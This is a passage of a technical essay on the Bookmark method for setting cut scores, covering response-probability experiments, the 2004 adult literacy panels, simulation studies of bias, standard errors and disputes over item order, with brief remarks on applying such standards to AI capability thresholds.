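| Basic quantitative | item 11; 235; 25.4% | item 10.5; 244; 29.2% | item 14; 283; 51.7% |
| Intermediate quantitative | item 26; 284; 52.4% | item 25; 307; 67.6% | item 30; 349; 88.9% |
| Advanced quantitative | item 39; 323; 77.0% | item 38; 351.5; 90.0% | item 39; 389; 97.8% |

From left to right, the bookmarks should move to earlier items while the cut scores stay the same. In prose literacy, the bookmarks move earlier between RP50 and RP67, and the cut scores for the two are within 16 points of each other. The bookmarks hardly move between RP67 and RP80. In quantitative literacy, they move earlier by only an item or less between RP50 and RP67, and all three then move later, not earlier, between RP67 and RP80.

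The Advanced quantitative cut is the clearest example. The median bookmark was on item 39 in both groups, but the cut score was 323 under RP50 and 389 under RP80. The RP50 cut places 23 percent of American adults at the Advanced level in quantitative literacy, while the RP80 cut places about 2 percent there.

The National Research Council printed every panelist's placements with the matching cut scores, so readers can work out how far the bookmarks should have moved. To keep the Advanced quantitative cut near 323, the RP80 panelists would have needed to mark item 21 instead of item 39. In the prose booklets, a cut of 276 is at item 23 under RP50 and item 14 under RP80. The required moves are smaller at the easy end. An RP80 panelist who wanted the RP67 group's Basic prose cut of 211 needed to mark item 3 or 4, and the median panelist marked item 6.

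### How much the panelists adjusted

The committee also analysed the first-round placements, which panelists made before they saw one another's bookmarks. It pooled all 252 judgments and estimated the effect of the RP after allowing for literacy area and level. Each extra percentage point of RP moved the bookmark 0.07 items earlier, or about two items between RP50 and RP80, an effect just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075). Each extra percentage point also raised the cut score by 1.33 points (p < 0.001). Between RP50 and RP80, that adds up to about 40 points, which is most of the width of one of the survey's 1992 literacy levels.

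Panelists who ignored the RP would have produced a gap of similar size. If a bookmark stays at the same item, changing from RP50 to RP80 raises the cut score by 32 points at item 6 of the prose booklets and 38 at item 20. In the quantitative booklets, the increase is 50 points at item 26 and 66 at item 39. The panelists seem to have offset only a small part of this increase by moving their bookmarks.

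Separate tests for each literacy area and level compared RP50 and RP80 with RP67, for 18 comparisons in all. Even at a lenient 10 percent significance level, bookmark placements differed significantly in only 2 of them, while cut scores differed in 10. Panelists should have placed their bookmarks later under RP50 than under RP67, and earlier under RP80. They did so in seven of the nine RP50 comparisons but only four of the nine RP80 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

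Gaps between items account for some of the disagreement, because a panelist can only choose a cut score where an item is located. For example, in the RP80 prose booklet, a bookmark on item 20 gives a cut of 289 and one on item 22 gives 314. But these gaps would push the RP80 cut down as often as up relative to the others, so they don't explain why the median RP80 cut was the highest of the three in eight of the nine combinations of area and level.

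The small number of tables is a more serious weakness. In Basic quantitative literacy, the five panelists at one RP67 table finished on items 4 to 6, with cuts between 211 and 217. The five at the other RP67 table finished on items 15 and 16, with cuts of 271 and 272. The median of 244 is halfway between 217 and 271, and no panelist chose a cut near it. The two tables had identical instructions, yet their cuts differed by more than the RP50 and RP80 medians did.

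The tables had already split this way in the first round. Panelists placed those bookmarks individually, but only after studying and discussing the booklet with their table for up to two hours. The committee's significance tests accounted for each panelist making several judgments, but not for tablemates influencing one another. The tests therefore overstate how much independent evidence there is, and a p-value below 0.001 is less conclusive than it looks.

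In a second session in September 2004, all 30 panelists used RP67. Together with the July tables, they provide four sets of RP67 cut scores, which also show how much panels vary when the RP stays the same. The medians were 197, 211, 208 and 227 for Basic prose, and 216, 271, 244 and 245 for Basic quantitative literacy. A single difference of 20 or 30 points between RP groups could therefore easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, in which cut scores rise with the RP by nearly the amount that the formula adds when the bookmark stays in the same place.

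### What panelists said about the RP

On a follow-up questionnaire, the committee asked panelists whether they would have placed their bookmarks earlier or later under a different RP. Of the 37 who answered, 27 described the right adjustments, so most evidently understood that a stricter definition of success calls for an earlier bookmark. The other ten didn't get the direction right, even after training from one of the method's developers and two passes through the procedure. The question was only about direction, and the difficult part is deciding how far to move the bookmark.

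Panelists also told the committee that RP50 was hard to apply because a 50 percent chance gave them little help in deciding where to stop. Williams and Schulz (2005) found the same when they compared RP50 with RP67 for NAEP, and again the higher RP tended to produce the higher cut score.

The literacy session offers no clear sign that panelists disagreed more under RP50, as might be expected if it were much harder to use than the other values. The standard deviation of the Basic prose cuts was 14.3 points under RP50, 6.9 under RP67 and 15.5 under RP80. For Basic quantitative literacy, the figures were 12.9, 29.5 and 11.5, and the large RP67 figure comes from two tables whose cuts diverged. Discomfort with a 50–50 chance is a reasonable ground for avoiding RP50, but it doesn't show that panelists use 67 percent accurately.

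### Random assignment to 67 or 80 percent

Peter Baldwin, who had criticized the mathematical case for RP67, later tested the choice of response probability in an experiment with Margolis and other colleagues (*The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, 2020). They randomly assigned content experts to use either 67 or 80 percent. The two groups should have set very similar cut scores, but their scores differed substantially, and the researchers question whether content experts can make the consistent judgments the method requires. Under the Rasch model, a panel that ignored the change from 67 to 80 percent would raise its cut score by 0.68 logits.

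This experiment rules out one explanation of the literacy results, that the cut scores disagreed because panelists found 50 percent difficult to work with. The Bookmark developers considered 50 percent conceptually difficult for panelists, but they did not reject 80. The experiment compared 67 with 80 percent, and the cut scores still disagreed.

### Easier and harder booklets

Judges could fail to adjust to the RP in at least two ways, with different consequences. Some may have a fixed idea of what "likely to succeed" means, perhaps a 70 percent chance, and apply it whatever number the trainer gives them. Others may pick a place in the booklet that feels right for the level, such as a third of the way through for "basic". Both kinds of judge leave the bookmark where it is when the RP changes, so researchers can't tell them apart by varying the RP.

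Changing the difficulty of the booklet can show whether judges apply the rule or choose a page by its position. In the five-item booklet from the earlier sections, a judge who applies a 67 percent rule to a borderline examinee of ability 1.0 marks item 4, for a cut of 0.81. If every item is half a logit harder, the same judge says yes to only two items and marks item 3, so the cut is still 0.81. A judge who chooses the fourth page by its position marks item 4 in both booklets, and the cut rises from 0.81 to 1.31.

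The table below shows the change in the cut score for each kind of judge, assuming the Rasch model and items spaced closely enough that the gaps between them do not matter.

| How the judge places the bookmark | RP raised from 67 to 80 percent | Booklet half a logit harder |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the stated RP to a borderline examinee | no change | no change |
| Applies a private idea of "likely", whatever the RP | up 0.68 | no change |
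| Chooses a place in the booklet | up 0.68 | up 0.50 |

Clauser and colleagues ran an experiment on how the difficulty of the ordered item booklet affected where content experts placed their bookmarks. The results suggested that booklets of different difficulty can lead to substantial, systematic differences in cut scores, which should not depend on the booklet used.

This is a more serious problem for the method than the results of the RP experiments. If judges only had their own idea of what "likely" means, an agency could find out what it was and set the RP to match. But no RP can correct for judges who choose a place in the booklet, because the cut score then depends on which items the booklet contains. A testing programme that added difficult items to measure its best students more precisely would raise its passing standard without anyone deciding to. A capability trigger would rise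 in the same way if evaluators replaced easy AI tasks with harder ones and asked a new panel to apply the same wording.

The same five researchers carried out this experiment and the one on 67 and 80 percent, so a replication by another team would be valuable. The results also don't rule out a possibility between the two extremes, in which panelists judge each item partly on its merits and partly by comparison with its neighbours. A moderately hard item may then look easy in a hard booklet, and the cut score would shift by only part of the difference in difficulty between booklets.

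The literacy placements don't fit the idea that panelists only chose a place in the booklet either. The two RP67 tables that split over Basic quantitative literacy read the same booklet, but one stopped around item 5 and the other around item 15, so they weren't guided by a shared feeling that "basic" ends at a certain page. The tables probably reached different views of what the description required, and members of each table then stayed close to its view.

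Randomly ordered booklets, which Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and Gerrow studied in 2011, can show more clearly whether judges follow the rule literally or choose a place in the booklet. Suppose a borderline examinee has the required chance of success on 30 items out of 50. In a properly ordered booklet, a judge who follows the rule stops at page 31. If the same items are in random order, the first item on which the examinee falls short of the required chance appears, on average, between pages 2 and 3. A judge who follows the rule literally would stop there, producing a cut score that depends on the random order. A judge who is choosing a place would continue to about page 31. Any judge who reads the items carefully should also notice that they aren't getting steadily harder.

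### Why judges might not adjust

Katz (2019) argues in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* that the Bookmark method still requires panelists to estimate probabilities, although its advocates present it as a way to avoid this. Each time panelists decide whether to turn the page, they have to judge whether a borderline examinee would succeed 67 percent of the time. If Katz is right, what psychologists know about probability judgments should apply to Bookmark panelists too.

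Katz describes experiments in which people learned the prices of objects such as mobile phones and then estimated the prices of new ones. Von Helversen and Rieskamp (2008) found that people's answers best fitted a simple shortcut of counting the new phone's features, such as a camera or internet access, and giving the typical price of phones with the same count. In other experiments, Nilsson, Olsson and Juslin (2005) compared five models of how people judge probabilities. In the most successful model, people compare a new case with all the similar cases they remember.

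Neither shortcut gives the panelist an obvious way to use the response probability. The literacy committee described a person at the Basic level in prose as able to locate information in "brief, commonplace text" but likely to have trouble drawing conclusions from it. A panelist might check whether an item involves a brief text and a simple search, and turn the page if it does. The result is the same whether the instructions specify 50, 67 or 80 percent. Comparing an item with remembered students is similarly unaffected by the percentage, unless the panelist can recall how often those students succeeded and not just whether they usually did.

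This explanation fits the experiments but is still a conjecture. Katz draws on studies that used laboratory tasks, and he presents his own account as a theory that needs further development. The account does suggest one easy improvement to the wording. Katz cites evidence that frequencies influence people more than proportions do, so panelists might respond better to "20 out of 30 borderline students" than to "a probability of .67".

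Katz also gives a reason to discount the literacy questionnaire. People can report only the mental steps they are aware of, so asking panelists about their reasoning doesn't reveal how they reached a judgment. The 27 panelists who knew which way the bookmark should move may not have used that knowledge while working through the booklet.

### Reasons for keeping the method

The literacy committee acknowledged that its results might lead people to doubt cut scores from the Bookmark method, but it kept the method. It argued that the panelists' difficulty was not very surprising, since people are known to have trouble with probabilities. To adjust perfectly, a judge would have to know in advance how likely people at each level were to answer every item correctly. The committee had chosen qualified panelists, given them clear instructions and allowed plenty of time for questions. Of the 34 panelists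 who filled in the evaluation form, 32 were satisfied or very satisfied with their table's cut scores.

Evidence of this sort can show that a session was well run, but not whether its cut scores are right. The RP50, RP67 and RP80 tables had the same trainer and the same kind of panelists, and were run with the same care, yet they set the boundary for Intermediate quantitative literacy at 284, 307 and 349 respectively. Because the procedure was equally good for all three, it gives no reason to trust one result over the others.

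The committee's data did not favour any particular RP, so it chose the 67 percent recommended by the developers and discarded the July judgments made under RP50 and RP80. Its final calculations combined the remaining July judgments with those from September.

Mitzel and his co-authors, who developed the Bookmark method, anticipated this problem. In their 2001 account of the method, which the National Research Council quotes, they argued that a panelist's failure to understand the RP doesn't invalidate a cut score, any more than ignorance of item response theory invalidates a reader's interpretation of a test score. The comparison is weak because a reader's knowledge of the theory has no effect on the test score, while a panelist's interpretation of "67 percent" goes into the calculation of the cut score. If the panelist has 80 percent in mind, the formula adds the wrong amount.

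Schulz and Mitzel offer a better defence. They hold that panelists are experts in what students should know, and that the probability judgment shouldn't overwhelm that expertise. On this view, the bookmark mainly records which skills belong to a level, and the RP is a technical setting that the organisers can choose for convenience. But this makes the choice of RP more important, because if panelists mark the same skills whatever the RP is, the person who chooses it also decides how many people pass. In an illustration by Kolstad, a judge's upper bookmark gives a cut of 286 at RP65 and 252 at RP50. He remarks that the boards that set standards rarely notice this effect.

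Supporters of the method also reply that agencies can avoid the problem by always using 67 percent. Baldwin reports this reply in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* and says it is persuasive largely because of the information argument, which he rejects. The reply would succeed for a different reason if panelists naturally took "likely" to mean about two chances in three. In 2001, the method's developers listed whether they do as an open question, along with whether panelists understand the RP and whether changing it would systematically move their cut scores.

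The experiments show that changing the instructions or the booklet can move cut scores. They haven't established what probability panelists have in mind, and the results with easier and harder booklets cast doubt on whether it is a fixed number. Using a response probability of 67 percent every time makes cut scores comparable from one year to the next, provided the booklets are also equally difficult.

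## Simulation studies of error in Bookmark cut scores

Experiments with real panelists can show that two cut scores disagree, but not which is further from what the panelists meant, because panelists can't report the ability they have in mind as a point on the scale. In a simulation, researchers create the data from a model, as *Module 42 Simulation Studies in Psychometrics* (2025) explains. They can decide that a simulated judge intends a cut of 1.2, work out where that judge would place the bookmark, and compare the resulting cut score with 1.2.

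Mark Reckase proposed this approach in 2006. His target was not a "true" cut score, which Cizek's definition of standard setting, described in *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), also leaves out, but the cut score that an individual panelist intends. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, compares it to a test taker's ability, which nobody observes directly and which statisticians estimate from answers. The panelist's bookmark likewise gives an estimate of the intended cut, and the error is

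error = estimated cut − intended cut

Bias is the average of this error over many repetitions, and the spread of the estimates shows how precise the method is. A method can have low bias and high precision even if the panelist's standard is foolish, because the estimates are compared only with the standard the panelist intended.

### The error of a perfect judge

A Bookmark cut score can be wrong even when the judge makes no mistake. The five-item booklet described earlier has RP67 locations of −0.49, 0.31, 0.81, 1.61 and 2.31. Suppose a judge intends a cut of 1.2 and knows every probability exactly. A borderline examinee of ability 1.2 has a 75 percent chance on item 3 and a 57 percent chance on item 4, so the judge places the bookmark on item 4. Lin's convention uses the item before the bookmark, so the cut score is 0.81, which is 0.39 logits below the intended cut.

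The error comes from the gap between items 3 and 4. Any intended cut from 0.81 up to 1.61 leads to the same bookmark and the same cut score, so the error can be anything from zero to −0.80. It is never positive because the convention always rounds down. Setting the cut score at the marked item instead would round up to 1.61, an error of +0.41. The midpoint between the two items, 1.21, is nearly right here and would be off by at most 0.40 in either direction for any intended cut between them.

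Rounding down makes a school standard more lenient but a capability trigger stricter.

### Reckase's comparison with the Angoff method

Reckase simulated a single panelist using the Angoff and Bookmark methods, with items that followed the Rasch and three-parameter models. According to Wyse, the Angoff method generally recovered the intended cut more accurately. The Bookmark method could produce a large bias, depending on where the intended cut fell among the items. The Angoff method also has a mechanical flaw, because panelists round their estimates. Reckase modelled this as rounding to two decimal places.

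The five items show why rounding causes so little error. An Angoff judge who intends a cut score of 1.2 and makes no mistakes would write 0.92, 0.83, 0.75, 0.57 and 0.40. Their sum, 3.47, corresponds to an ability of about 1.195. Rounding each number to the nearest ten percent would still give about 1.23, because the five rounding errors partly cancel. A Bookmark judge supplies only one page number, so there are no other errors to offset an error in it.

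This comparison favours the Angoff method because it assumes that a person can write down 0.57 when the true figure is 0.574. In a 2006 reply, Matthew Schulz objected to how Reckase had modelled judges' errors and defended the Bookmark method, arguing that real Angoff panelists are inconsistent. Reckase then ran a second simulation in which he shifted the Angoff panelist's ratings toward the middle of the probability scale, a tendency similar to one Bejar had found in real judges. The change affected the estimated cut score, and Reckase called for research with other models of error.

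If the Angoff judge moves every estimate for the five items a fifth of the way toward 50 percent, 0.92 becomes 0.83 and 0.40 becomes 0.42. The sum falls to 3.28 and the cut to 0.99, an error of −0.21. That is still smaller than the perfect Bookmark judge's error of −0.39, but adding items would help only the Bookmark judge. With an item every 0.1 logits, the perfect Bookmark judge's error could not exceed 0.1, but an Angoff judge who is drawn toward 50 percent on every item would still make the same kind of mistake.

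Schulz's complaint about the error models therefore concerned the design of the simulation, and Reckase partly accepted it in his second study. The gap error comes from the Bookmark method itself. It occurs even when judges make no errors, so changing the error model cannot remove it.

Reckase and Schulz also disagreed about why, in a 2005 pilot for NAEP's mathematics test, panels using Mapmark, a variant of the Bookmark method, generally set slightly lower cut scores than panels using the Angoff method. Reckase attributed the difference to the downward bias from gaps. Schulz suggested that panelists had stopped too early because some items seemed out of order to them. Wyse notes that the study did not fully test either explanation. By 2008, Ferrara, Perie and Johnson, in *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, were citing the exchange as a sign that the Bookmark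 method may give lower cuts than panelists intend, though they were also presenting an alternative to it.

Field comparisons of the Bookmark and Angoff methods can't establish whether Bookmark cut scores are biased. Lin describes a 2002 study by Buckendahl and colleagues in which teachers set a passing score on a 69-item mathematics test. The Bookmark group's average was slightly higher, at 35.6 items against 33.4 for the Angoff group. But the researchers counted the items before each bookmark and used no response probability, so Reckase's gap error, which arises when a bookmark is converted to a location on the ability scale, could not occur in the same form. Wyse also points out that even when two methods agree, both may be biased in the same direction.

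### Different ways for a judge to be wrong

Comparing two kinds of fallible judge who use the same booklet shows how much the choice of error model matters. Both intend a cut of 1.2. The first pictures an examinee whose ability is too high or too low, by an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and judges every item consistently for that examinee. The second pictures the right examinee but misjudges the difficulty of each item, with a separate error of the same standard deviation, and stops at the first item that seems too hard.

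The table gives each judge's average error under Lin's convention, with the standard deviation of the cut scores in brackets. The long booklet has an item every 0.1 logits, and the intended cut lies halfway between two of them.

| Judge | Five-item booklet | Long booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | −0.39 (0) | −0.05 (0) |
| Pictures the wrong examinee | −0.35 (0.51) | −0.05 (0.50) |
| Misjudges each item separately | −0.42 (0.47) | −0.50 (0.32) |

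A longer booklet nearly eliminates the bias for a judge who pictures the wrong examinee, but slightly increases it for a judge who makes a separate error on each item. In the long booklet, this second judge reads ten items in the last logit below the intended cut, and a single mistaken "no" ends the task. A mistaken "yes" on an item above the cut does much less harm, because the judge can still stop at the next item, which is harder. Zieky and Perie's advice to read past the first "no" should reduce this bias, but the size of the reduction depends on what panelists do when their later answers conflict with that "no".

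A simulation can't show which kind of judge is more like a real panelist, because the researcher chooses the error model in advance. Both −0.05 and −0.50 are correctly calculated for the same booklet and size of error. Choosing between them would require evidence about how panelists' errors on neighbouring items are related, and a panelist who places only one bookmark provides very little.

Reckase's framework also assumes that panelists have an intended cut in mind before they open the booklet. The experiment by Clauser and colleagues casts doubt on this assumption. A panelist who goes by position in the booklet has no intended cut to compare with the estimated one. Simulations therefore show how well the method would work for panelists who understand it. A large error in such a simulation, like the one produced by wide gaps between items, is useful evidence of a problem with the method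 because it can't be due to panelists' mistakes. A small error is much weaker evidence that a real panel's cut score is accurate.

### Why two response probabilities rarely give the same cut

Wyse found in 2011 that, with a real booklet, even judges who adjust their bookmarks perfectly would rarely set exactly the same cut score under two RPs. For example, a Rasch item with difficulty 1.000 has an RP67 location of 1.708. For a judge to reach the same cut score under RP50, the booklet must also contain an item with difficulty 1.708. The two RPs would agree if an agency built a booklet with items exactly 0.708 logits apart, but those gaps would allow errors of up to 0.708 logits under either RP.

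Wyse applied this to two state tests whose panels had used RP50. He treated each panelist's final cut as the intended one and calculated where a consistent judge would have placed the bookmark under RP67. On a fifth-grade science test with 35 items and 14 panelists, the median for the lower of two cuts fell from 0.262 to 0.172, the mean fell from 0.189 to 0.121, and 8 percent more students would have passed. The change in pass rate is this large partly because a Rasch-scaled test has only one ability estimate for each raw score, so a small shift in the cut can reclassify every student with a given raw score, or no students at all. For the science test's upper cut, the median fell from 0.763 to 0.743 and no student's result would have changed.

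On an eleventh-grade reading test with 70 items and three cuts, the changes ranged from 0.2 to 2 percent of students. Under RP50, one reading panelist's intended cut lay just below the next item, with a gap of 0.004. Under RP67, the same cut fell into a gap of 0.703, and the estimate dropped by 0.304.

All the RP67 cuts were lower, but this doesn't mean that RP67 is the more lenient rule. Wyse treated the RP50 cuts as the true values, so they had no gap error and only the RP67 cuts were rounded. Starting from the RP67 cuts would have made the RP50 cuts lower. The direction also depends on which item sets the cut. Wyse describes using the first item on which the examinee has less than a 67 percent chance, but that item's location is always above the intended cut, so the RP67 cuts would have been higher. The lower cuts reported are consistent with using the item before it.

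Gaps alone could cause some of the disagreement in the experiments on real panels, but the typical difference they produced in Wyse's science test was under a tenth of a logit. Panelists who ignore a change from RP50 to RP67 raise the cut score by 0.71 logits. The steady rise in cut scores at the 2004 literacy session looks much more like the result of panelists not adjusting than the effect of gaps.

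### Booklet length, spacing and the choice of average

If items are evenly spaced and the intended cut is equally likely to fall anywhere, Lin's convention sets the cut too low by half a gap on average. Keeping that shortfall to 0.05 logits across a range of four logits takes about 40 items. Uneven spacing is worse, because a wide gap catches more of the possible cuts and also causes larger errors. The average shortfall is then

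(m² + s²) / (2m)

where m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps.

The gaps in Wyse's science test had a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.115, which gives an average shortfall of 0.115, twice the figure for even spacing. The reading test had twice as many items, but its average shortfall at RP67 was larger. Its gaps had a mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.142, which gives a shortfall of 0.152, three times the figure for even spacing. In practice the shortfall may be smaller than the formula gives, because the widest gaps are often at the ends of a booklet, where few panelists stop.

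Agencies can fill gaps with items from outside the current test. The South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 Grade 3 Reading SC READY Standard Setting Report* (2017) describes a 49-item booklet that included past items for this purpose. This is hard to do well because, as Wyse observed, only the gaps near the cut matter, and nobody knows where the cut will be until the panel has met.

A larger panel doesn't remove the gap error, because rounding down can lower a judge's cut but never raise it. The choice between mean and median makes some difference. Suppose five perfect judges intend cuts of 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, which average 1.2. In the five-item booklet their estimated cuts are 0.31, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 and 1.61. The median is 0.81, which includes the middle judge's full rounding error. The mean is 0.87, because it averages five different rounding errors. When judges are spread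 over several gaps, the mean's error settles near half a gap, while the median's can be anything from zero to a full gap. However, a careless panelist affects the mean more than the median.

Errors in the estimated difficulties add to all this. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly

1 / √(N × P(1 − P))

where N is the number of test takers and P(1 − P) is averaged over them. If that average is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.02 logits with 10,000 test takers and 0.10 with 500. With 10,000, two items that are truly 0.1 logits apart almost always appear in the right order. With 500, they appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The error also goes directly into the cut score, which is the estimated location of a single item. State testing programmes can usually ignore it, but evaluators with results from only a few dozen AI models could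 not.

### Standard errors of Bookmark cut scores

A standard error estimates how much the cut score would vary if the agency repeated the session with another panel. The usual calculation for the Bookmark method treats each table as a separate small panel and uses the table medians from the second round, before the tables discuss their judgments with each other. The standard deviation of those medians, divided by the square root of the number of tables, is the standard error of their average.

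Suppose four tables have medians of 582, 596, 604 and 618 on a scale with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. Their average is 600, their standard deviation is 15.1, and the standard error is 15.1 / 2, or about 7.5 points. This is typical of applications by the method's developers, for which Lin reports average standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08 scale standard deviations. With only four tables, however, the 95 percent confidence interval is 600 plus or minus about 24 points, or 576 to 624. If scores are normally distributed, 22 percent of test takers score above 576 and 11 percent score above 624.

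Tables can disagree much more than this. For the two RP67 tables that disagreed over Basic quantitative literacy in 2004, the same formula gives a standard error of 27 to 30 points on the literacy scale.

Statisticians can also estimate standard errors from a model of the judgments. Engelhard (2008), in *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, analysed a modified Bookmark session in which 21 panelists set three cuts for Michigan's third-grade mathematics test. His version of the Rasch model treats the level a panelist assigns to an item as a response, and estimates the panelist's severity, the item's judged difficulty and the effect of the round. The standard error for the highest cut rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.25 in the third, although discussion is supposed to bring panelists together, while the standard errors for the other two cuts hardly changed.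 These figures are on the scale of the judgment model, which Wyse warns is typically not the scale of the test, so they can't be compared with the developers' 0.07.

None of these standard errors includes an error that all the panelists share. Five perfect judges who intend cuts of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 would all mark item 4 in the five-item booklet. Their cut scores would all be 0.81, so the standard error would be zero, but 0.81 is 0.39 logits below the average cut they intended. Wide gaps between items can therefore reduce the standard error while making the cut score less accurate. Lin gives the Bookmark method full marks for identifying the true standard because its standard errors are small, but concedes that nobody can be sure where the true cut lies.

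## Studies of judges who disagree with the item order

A simulated judge who misjudges each item separately tends to stop too early. Real panelists have a related problem when they disagree with the order of the items in the booklet.

Suppose page 9 of a mathematics booklet asks students to divide by a fraction, and page 12 asks them to read a value from a bar chart. A panelist thinks the borderline student has at least a 67 percent chance on every item up to page 12 except the one on page 9. No single bookmark expresses this view, because marking page 9 would exclude three items the panelist thinks the student can do, while marking page 13 would include one the panelist thinks is too hard. If pages 8 and 12 have RP67 locations of 0.30 and 0.85, those are the cuts the two bookmarks would produce under Lin's convention. In a population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 38 percent of students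 score above the first cut and 20 percent above the second.

Item disordinality is a mismatch between the order of items that panelists perceive and the order in the data. In a 2001 study that Lin describes, Skaggs and Tessema used the term for disagreement among judges about the item order.

### How common and how large the disagreement is

Lewis and Green, two of the method's developers, wrote in 1997 that disordinality was an issue in almost every application of the method. Lin reports that 15 percent of the panel that set standards for Alaska's high school graduation exam disagreed at least somewhat with the item order, and another 14 percent were neutral. Even so, 88 percent said they would defend the cut scores. The survey didn't count disputed items, so we can't tell how many disputes concerned items near a cut score, where they do the most harm.

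Angoff ratings show the size of the mismatch more clearly, because each panelist gives a number for every item. In the New South Wales data, teachers put the success rate on item 16 at 90 percent, compared with a modelled 55 percent. They rated item 8 slightly harder, at 87 percent, but MacCann and Stanley's estimates from students' answers made it about 2.8 logits easier than item 16, which implies a success rate of roughly 95 percent. In an ordered booklet, these teachers would have found item 16 far behind item 8, even though they considered item 16 slightly easier.

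Some of these errors follow a pattern. *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings* (Wyse and Babcock, 2019) describes how panelists commonly pull their ratings toward the middle of the probability scale, and proposes two ratios of standard deviations for detecting this. In 2020, Wyse and Babcock reported that panelists also misjudge easy and hard items in bookmark-type ratings. A uniform pull toward the middle would keep the items in order but make them seem closer in difficulty, so a small additional error could reverse two neighbouring items.

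### Why the two orders differ

Lewis and Green gave two reasons why panelists disagree with the item order. Panelists come from places with different curricula, and they can't always estimate difficulty accurately. Different curricula can cause disagreement even when no one is wrong. If borderline students succeed on an item 85 percent of the time in schools that taught the topic and 35 percent of the time elsewhere, an equal mix of the two groups succeeds 60 percent of the time. A teacher from a school that taught the topic will think the item is too late in the booklet, and a teacher from elsewhere will think it is too early.

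Untaught material tends to end up near the back of the booklet, after the bookmark, where the standard doesn't require it. Lin considers this sensitivity to teaching a strength of the method, but it is a drawback for an agency that wants to use the standard to push schools to teach material they have neglected.

Panelists may also not know an item's content. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) studied the rule that Angoff judges must rate every item, and suggest that unfamiliar content can look harder than it is and so lower the passing score. A Bookmark panelist might similarly set the bookmark at an unfamiliar item that borderline examinees would find manageable.

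Two trials by AQA, an English examination board, provide evidence about the items themselves. The second, which Fowles describes in *A Further Trial of a Bookmark Approach to Grading Objective Tests* (2011), used a November 2004 science test on metals from the GCSE, the qualification that most English pupils take at 16. Weaker candidates sat a Foundation paper and stronger ones a Higher paper. Each paper had 36 items, 18 of which were in both.

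The order of difficulty of the shared items differed between the two groups. Item C18 was slightly harder than C11 for candidates on the Foundation paper, where 49 percent answered C18 correctly and 53 percent answered C11 correctly. It was much easier than C11 for candidates on the Higher paper, where the figures were 87 and 74 percent. Each sample had about 5,000 candidates, so chance is unlikely to explain reversals of this size. Fowles left four of the shared items out of the booklet because no single order suited both groups. Two judges could have correctly ranked C11 and C18 in different orders if one pictured a Foundation candidate and the other pictured a Higher candidate.

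The design of the questions also affected the order of the items. More than half the Foundation items belonged to questions that asked candidates to match four words to four gaps. A candidate who places three words correctly gets the fourth by elimination, so an item's difficulty depends partly on the others in its question. The booklet presented each item separately, and one judge said they had to assume the items were independent. Another thought that some later items needed only simple recall while earlier ones needed more processing. For example, this judge considered interpreting a graph more demanding than remembering that sodium floats on water.

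Some disputes about order concern differences too small to matter. Five of the Foundation items had success rates between 78 and 80 percent, so their order was almost arbitrary, but the booklet didn't mark which items were effectively tied. With smaller calibration samples, more items would be in the wrong order by chance.

Scoring rules can also change the item order. Correcting for guessing places multiple-choice items later, relative to written ones, than students' raw success rates would. The choice of response probability has a modest effect on the overall order. Lin cites a 2004 study by Beretvas in which the orders under RP50, RP67 and RP80 correlated at 0.93 to 0.99. But a high correlation across a booklet can hide a large shift in one item's position, such as that of the capital gains task in the adult literacy survey.

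### What eight English judges meant by 67 percent

The AQA trial also tested how consistently judges applied the response probability. For each of grades C, A and F, eight judges marked the last item that they thought a borderline candidate would have at least a two-in-three chance of answering correctly. AQA had already set the grade boundaries by statistical methods, so Fowles could calculate the probability that a candidate at each boundary would correctly answer the item each judge had marked. If a judge's choice agreed with the statistical boundary, this probability would be about 67 percent.

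| | Grade C, Foundation | Grade C, Higher | Grade A, Higher | Grade F, Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the eight judges | 51% | 69% | 64% | 55% |
| Average | 61% | 76% | 85% | 71% |
| Highest of the eight judges | 74% | 84% | 96% | 81% |
| Judge 1 | 71% | 82% | 96% | 66% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 82% | 64% | 80% |

For grade A, the highest and lowest figures correspond to cuts about 2.6 logits apart. The judges' average boundary for that grade was four marks below the statistical boundary, but their averages for the other grades were within one or two marks. In the first AQA trial, on a general studies test, judges varied so much that Fowles questioned whether they could legitimately have negotiated a common boundary.

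Fowles suggests that the judges lacked a shared understanding of "67% probability of success", and one judge commented that the probability was hard to picture. But the figures don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which each judge applies one private probability to every grade. Judge 1's figure is 96 percent for grade A and 66 percent for grade F, whereas Judge 3's is 64 percent for grade A and 80 percent for grade F. The judges may also have pictured different borderline candidates for each grade.

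The statistical boundaries are also uncertain. Each judge placed only one bookmark for grade C, but it gives percentages 10 to 19 points apart on the two papers, a difference that comes entirely from the boundaries and the item data. Fowles acknowledges that the statistical boundary for grade A might have been too high, in which case the judges were closer to 67 percent than they appear in the table.

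Fowles recommends showing judges items from earlier tests on which borderline candidates succeeded about 67 percent of the time, to give them a concrete example of the probability. She also proposes listing, for each possible pass mark, the item on which candidates with that mark come closest to a 67 percent chance of success. Judges would then choose the item that best represents the grade. They would no longer have to read through a booklet whose order they dispute, but they would still have to recognise a 67 percent chance of success.

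### How facilitators deal with disputed items

Lewis and Green recommended that panelists thoroughly discuss what each item measures and why it is harder than the one before. The usual item map has a space for the answer. Discussion can reveal that a panelist has misread an item, for instance by overlooking a second step in a problem. However, asking why an item is harder assumes that the printed order is right, and an inventive panel can find a reason for almost any order. Lin reports that discussion didn't completely resolve the disagreement in Skaggs and Tessema's study.

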